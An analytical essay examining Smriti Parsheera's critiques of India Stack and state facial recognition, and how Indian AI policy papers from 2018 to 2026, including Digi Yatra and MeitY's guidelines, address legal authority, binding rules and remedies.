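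Whether a system is suitable also depends on local conditions that no test of the software would reveal. When Parsheera wrote, there were plans to use facial recognition to take the attendance of pupils in Tamil Nadu's government schools and all government teachers in Gujarat. She pointed out that in a rural school such a system has to cope with power cuts, network failures, a shortage of devices and "prevailing power structures in the local community". If the network is down, a teacher who arrived on time may need the head to correct the record, and a head with a grudge can refuse. Officials may promise a manual alternative, but Jain and Parsheera warn that manual alternatives under Aadhaar often failed, and people could go without benefits they were entitled to.

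## Do the government's AI principles and guidelines meet her objections?

In *Stack is the New Black?*, Parsheera traces how India Stack went from an industry idea to the government's standard way of delivering services. The paper is about digital infrastructure and mentions AI only in passing, when she cites a national AI portal as an example of MeitY working with industry. But it is relevant to AI policy because MeitY's 2025 guidelines propose to spread AI through the same infrastructure.

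### How India Stack grew

The industry think tank iSPIRT devised India Stack as four layers of software that other programs could connect to. Aadhaar let people prove their identity remotely, and DigiLocker and eSign replaced paper documents and signatures. The payment system UPI moved money between banks. The consent system DEPA let people authorise one organisation to pass their data to another.

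Parsheera describes three later changes. The label came to cover products outside the four layers, such as the Covid vaccination platform CoWin. The government claimed the brand as its own, rarely acknowledging iSPIRT's part in it, and then began promoting the model abroad.

Parsheera compares the government's vision with international rankings, which are mixed. In 2021 the World Bank put India among 43 leaders in government technology. On the bank's 2016 Digital Adoption Index, India scored 0.8 out of 1 for government services but only 0.22 for expanding people's opportunities and welfare. The UN's 2020 e-government survey ranked India 100th of 193 countries. These scores are old, and she accepts that internet access has improved greatly. She also notes that such rankings tend to count the benefits of digital systems and neglect the risks.

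For the risks she turns to the OECD's principles for good public services in the digital age. India does well on the ones about speed and scale, but she finds four shortfalls:

- **Access.** Early in the Covid vaccine programme, people had to book through CoWin. The Supreme Court observed that this was denying vaccinations to people who lacked internet access or digital skills.
- **Participation.** Each department decides whether and how to consult the public. Written comments and closed meetings leave out many people in a country with wide gaps in literacy and language.
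- **Data protection.** The government has encouraged ever more data collection without passing the necessary safeguards at the same pace.
- **Accountability.** The company that runs UPI sets rules for banks and payment apps. Yet in 2019 the Central Information Commission refused to treat it as a public authority, so citizens cannot use the Right to Information Act to question it.

Her point about legal authority bears most directly on AI. She observes that the government often introduces digital systems through policies, blueprints and strategy papers, which lack the force of law. Aadhaar ran from 2010 on executive authority alone, and Parliament passed an Act for it only in 2016. In a manuscript version of *Stack is the New Black?*, she lists twelve India Stack products and finds no statutory or specific governing framework for eight of them. That count somewhat overstates the problem, because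 one of the eight is eOffice, which moves files between civil servants and hardly needs an Act of Parliament. Her objection is much stronger for Aarogya Setu, the Covid contact-tracing app, which is also among the eight.

Parsheera concludes that the government can achieve its vision only if it gives up "digital coercion", engages with its critics and builds institutions that can hold these systems to account. In a 2024 article for CASI, a centre for the study of India at the University of Pennsylvania, she gave examples of such coercion, including pressure from village officials and health workers to enrol for new digital health IDs. She also argued that the government must demonstrate the public benefits of such systems "in law and practice" rather than assume them.

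### Three questions for the AI documents

Her work suggests three questions to ask of any AI policy. Must a law authorise an intrusive system before a department deploys it? Do the rules bind state agencies? Can affected people find out about the system and get a remedy when it harms them?

Parsheera does not appear to have put these questions to the government's AI papers herself, so the answers below are based on her reasoning but are not her verdicts. None of the papers could bind anyone, so taking the second question literally would be unfair. It is fairer to ask whether each paper recommended that someone else make binding rules for the state.

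| Document | Law before deployment? | Binding rules for the state? | Disclosure and remedy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| National strategy, 2018 | Recommends a data protection law, but not as a condition | Only through that law | Ethics standards and audits; no route for complaints |
| Responsible AI papers, 2021 | No | Suggests more regulation where risks are higher | Both appear as principles, without a procedure |
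| Facial recognition paper, 2022 and 2024 | Calls a data protection law imperative, but not as a condition | Leaves open whether to use statute or voluntary codes | Proposes liability and an ethics committee |
| AI Governance Guidelines, 2025 | No | No; relies mainly on existing law | Encourages company reports and complaint channels |

### The 2018 strategy

Parsheera commented on the strategy soon after it appeared. *A Gendered Perspective on Artificial Intelligence* (*Proceedings of the 2018 ITU Kaleidoscope*) considered how the dominance of men in AI research affects what researchers build. NITI Aayog and an AI task force under the commerce ministry had both called for ethical standards, including audits for human bias, but she found their documents "conspicuously silent" on gender in AI education and research.

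She objected partly to who sets the agenda. AI researchers may have little interest in the health of rural Indian women, for example, because they lack funding and data for it. She wanted governments and the public to help choose the problems, rather than adapt tools that companies had made for something else. She also thought that fixing one application at a time, an approach she associated with NITI Aayog's paper, would meet only immediate needs and leave the biased data in place.

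The strategy was mainly a plan for using AI. NITI Aayog chose five sectors: healthcare, agriculture, education, smart cities and transport, as SCC Online's *Finalisation of National Artificial Intelligence Mission* (2018) records. On smart cities, it said that surveillance systems could help public safety by monitoring people's movements. The strategy's ethics chapter recommended a data protection law but also encouraged self-regulation.

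NITI Aayog agreed with Parsheera that India needed a data protection law but, unlike her, did not ask departments to wait for one. Under its strategy, a city could buy the cameras before Parliament passed the law.

Other Indian critics raised related objections. Abraham, Hickok and colleagues, in *NITI Aayog Discussion Paper*, welcomed the strategy as a significant step but thought it fell short on privacy, fairness and accountability. Aneja (2019), in *The Problem With India's 'AI for All' Strategy*, warned that AI "is not a silver bullet". Parsheera later made a similar criticism of India Stack, contrasting officials' faith in technology with the conditions in which people have to use it.

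### The principles of 2021

In February 2021 NITI Aayog adopted seven principles for responsible AI:

1. safety and reliability
2. equality
3. inclusivity and non-discrimination
4. privacy and security
5. transparency
6. accountability
7. protection and reinforcement of positive human values

The first paper derived its principles from the Constitution, which binds the state, so they carry more weight than a company's ethics code. The second paper, in August, explained how to put them into practice, dividing the work between government, companies and research institutions and favouring stricter regulation where AI could do more harm. A team at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras under Balaraman Ravindran contributed to both papers, according to CeRAI's *Responsible AI policy*.

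If a ration shop's camera fails to recognise a widow and the shopkeeper sends her home, that goes against the third principle, and the sixth implies that somebody should answer for it. But neither specifies which official she should approach, how soon that official must reply, or whether she will get the food she missed. Parsheera identified this weakness in 2018, when she worried that without strict enforcement, developers would interpret ethical guidelines flexibly. She was writing about companies, but a government department has much the same incentive when it judges its own project.

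### The Digi Yatra case study

NITI Aayog first tested its principles on facial recognition, with Digi Yatra, the airport boarding scheme, as the case study. The resulting paper comes closer to Parsheera's position than anything else in the series. The 2022 draft called a codified data protection regime "imperative", as Outlook Business' *Govt needs to bring codified data protection regime at earliest* reported, and recommended rigorous standards for storing and retaining biometric data.

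Later events support her complaint about timing. NITI Aayog gave the public until 30 November 2022 to comment on its draft, *Adopting the Framework* (2022). Digi Yatra opened at Delhi, Bengaluru and Varanasi airports the next day, and Parliament did not pass the DPDP Act until eight months later. NITI Aayog had no power to delay the launch, and the aviation ministry had no duty to take its advice.

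The paper suggested making someone liable for harm from facial recognition and setting up an ethics committee to deal with bias and accountability. According to Biju Kumar, in *NITI Aayog calls for policy and legal reforms*, it said regulation could come "either through codes of practice, industry manuals and self-regulation" or through statute. The choice is crucial for Parsheera's purposes because a passenger can enforce a statute in court, but can usually only complain about a breach of an industry manual.

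The final version, NITI Aayog's *Adopting the Framework* (2024), is also a weaker statement of official views than the draft. In 2022 NITI Aayog called the Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy, the think tank that worked on the paper, its "Knowledge Partner". In 2024 it described the work as a study that Vidhi had conducted with NITI Aayog's money, and declined to vouch for the data or the method.

Digi Yatra was also an easy test. Biometric Update's *Digi Yatra needs more individual control over data privacy, NITI Aayog argues* explains that the scheme checks travellers who have signed up, while others can still show their documents to a security officer. The police uses that worry Parsheera most offer no such choice, since a protester cannot opt out of a camera on a surveillance van.

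Consent has been a problem even here. The India Forum's *Digi Yatra* (2024) describes reports of airport staff coercing or deceiving passengers into joining. In *We wrote to the Ministry of Civil Aviation*, Anushka Jain objected that the scheme could exclude people. She also drafted Save Our Privacy's reply to the NITI Aayog paper with Anupam Guha of the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay.

Many passengers evidently find Digi Yatra useful. Tech Observer's *Digi Yatra crosses 10 crore uses* reports that by May 2026 they had used the scheme 100 million times at 38 airports, and that the average check at the entrance had fallen from 15 seconds to 5. Saving ten seconds is a good enough reason for a traveller to choose a face scan, but a poor reason to force one on anyone. The reports of coercion therefore matter more to the case for Digi Yatra than its speed or popularity.

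### MeitY's committees and guidelines

MeitY's four committees of 2018 covered data and platforms, national missions, skills and policy, and legal and ethical issues. Like NITI Aayog, they could only advise. The ministry's next major text, the January 2025 report, proposed a database of AI incidents and a committee to coordinate ministries' work. The database could show officials where AI is doing harm. Opening it to the public would answer part of Parsheera's complaint about secrecy, but the database would not give an injured person a legal claim.

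Ravindran, whose team had contributed to the 2021 papers, chaired the committee that drafted the guidelines MeitY released in November 2025. The guidelines again contain seven principles, including "People First", accountability and "Innovation over Restraint". The last means that, other things being equal, the government should prefer responsible innovation to caution. Parsheera takes nearly the opposite view on facial recognition, since she wants the state to justify an intrusive system before using it.

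The committee recommended voluntary measures, such as transparency reports and ways for users to complain, and proposed a governance group to coordinate policy. Its practical advice was for industry and regulators. It neither set out a procedure for police to follow when scanning crowds nor told them to stop.

The committee also proposed combining AI with India's digital public infrastructure, which includes India Stack. Parsheera's criticisms of the Stack would then apply to AI policy too. If a welfare office adds an AI fraud check to a system that people must use to claim benefits, claimants cannot avoid the AI without giving up their benefits. If the check stopped someone's pension, a transparency report from the software company would do little to help them.

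### The case for light regulation

The government has a serious case for voluntary rules. In *India-AI Impact Summit 2026 reflects India's growing role in global AI discussions* (Press Information Bureau, 2025), MeitY described its approach as inclusive and "innovation-friendly" and said it had studied legal frameworks around the world. AI changes quickly, so a statute drafted around this year's products may fit next year's badly. Existing law also covers many of the harms. For example, using a cloned voice to trick a pensioner out of her savings is already fraud.

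Parsheera accepted much of this in 2018. She warned in the *Proceedings of the 2018 ITU Kaleidoscope* that "heavy-handed regulation and strict ex-ante controls" could stifle innovation, and that such rules presume a level of state capacity that is often missing. She preferred public ethical standards and "fairness by design", meaning that developers should consider bias from the start. She also wanted investment in better data and in tools to detect bias.

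This is in tension with her 2020 demand for a data protection law before any state or company use of facial recognition. The two positions are compatible if the strictness of the law depends on the danger. A company that builds a translation tool can reasonably start under general standards, while a police force that wants to identify everyone at a rally needs specific authority first. But her point about weak state capacity is still a problem for her argument, because a regulator that cannot supervise software companies may be no better at supervising the police.

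The argument from existing law is also much stronger for companies than for the state. Consumer law, criminal law and the Information Technology Act place duties on private firms. But the data protection statute contains a broad exemption that covers police use of facial recognition, so a person who objects must rely largely on the Constitution and the courts. The case for innovation does little to justify secrecy about a system that a police force has already bought.

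### The turn towards an AI law

In 2026 the government began to change course. By April it had formed the Artificial Intelligence Governance and Economic Group, which was set to advocate a unified legal framework for AI companies, including developers of chatbots and large language models, according to Aryan's *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* (2026). Vaishnaw's comments in June made the shift public. In July S. Krishnan, the ministry's top civil servant, said that "probably the time has come to look at a separate legislation" (The Pioneer, *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary*, 2026). He said officials could prepare a draft but gave no date for a law.

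Vaishnaw argued that the current IT law predated the rapid emergence of AI. Krishnan thought existing provisions had so far been adequate for early concerns such as deepfakes, but that an additional law might now be needed. The February rules on synthetic media already require platforms such as X and Instagram to remove AI-generated content within three hours of an order from a court or a competent authority. The rules protect people from some deepfakes and give officials faster control over what companies publish, but they place no matching duty on the officials' own use of AI. A law that followed the same pattern would not address Parsheera's main concern.

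The plans announced since then point mostly in that direction. In October Vaishnaw said the coming consultation paper would cover AI safety, deepfakes, harm to users and a "human-first" approach, according to *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (The New Indian Express, 2026). A human-first approach could include a pensioner's right to have an official review an AI decision. None of the topics specifically concerns police surveillance or welfare departments, though the list does not rule them out.

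According to Hindustan Times' *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month* (2026), the paper is also supposed to lay the foundation for a "techno-legal" framework. The term generally means building legal requirements into technology, for instance by having software record a person's consent before it shares their data. DEPA, the consent layer of India Stack, works this way, and Parsheera has criticised it. She argues that a smaller digital footprint can also empower people, whereas a state-backed system for sharing data encourages businesses to process more of it. Her objection would also apply to AI. Software can enforce a limit on how long the police keep a face scan, but somebody still has to decide whether they may take it.

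On 23 October Vaishnaw said the risks of AI now warranted a law, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026). When Hindustan Times reported the delay on 6 December, the government had published neither a bill nor the consultation paper, so it is still unknown whether the law will cover the government's own use of AI.

The consultation will test one of Parsheera's complaints. Under a 2014 policy, ministries are supposed to publish draft laws and a summary of the public's comments, but a ministry can skip these steps if it considers them infeasible or undesirable.
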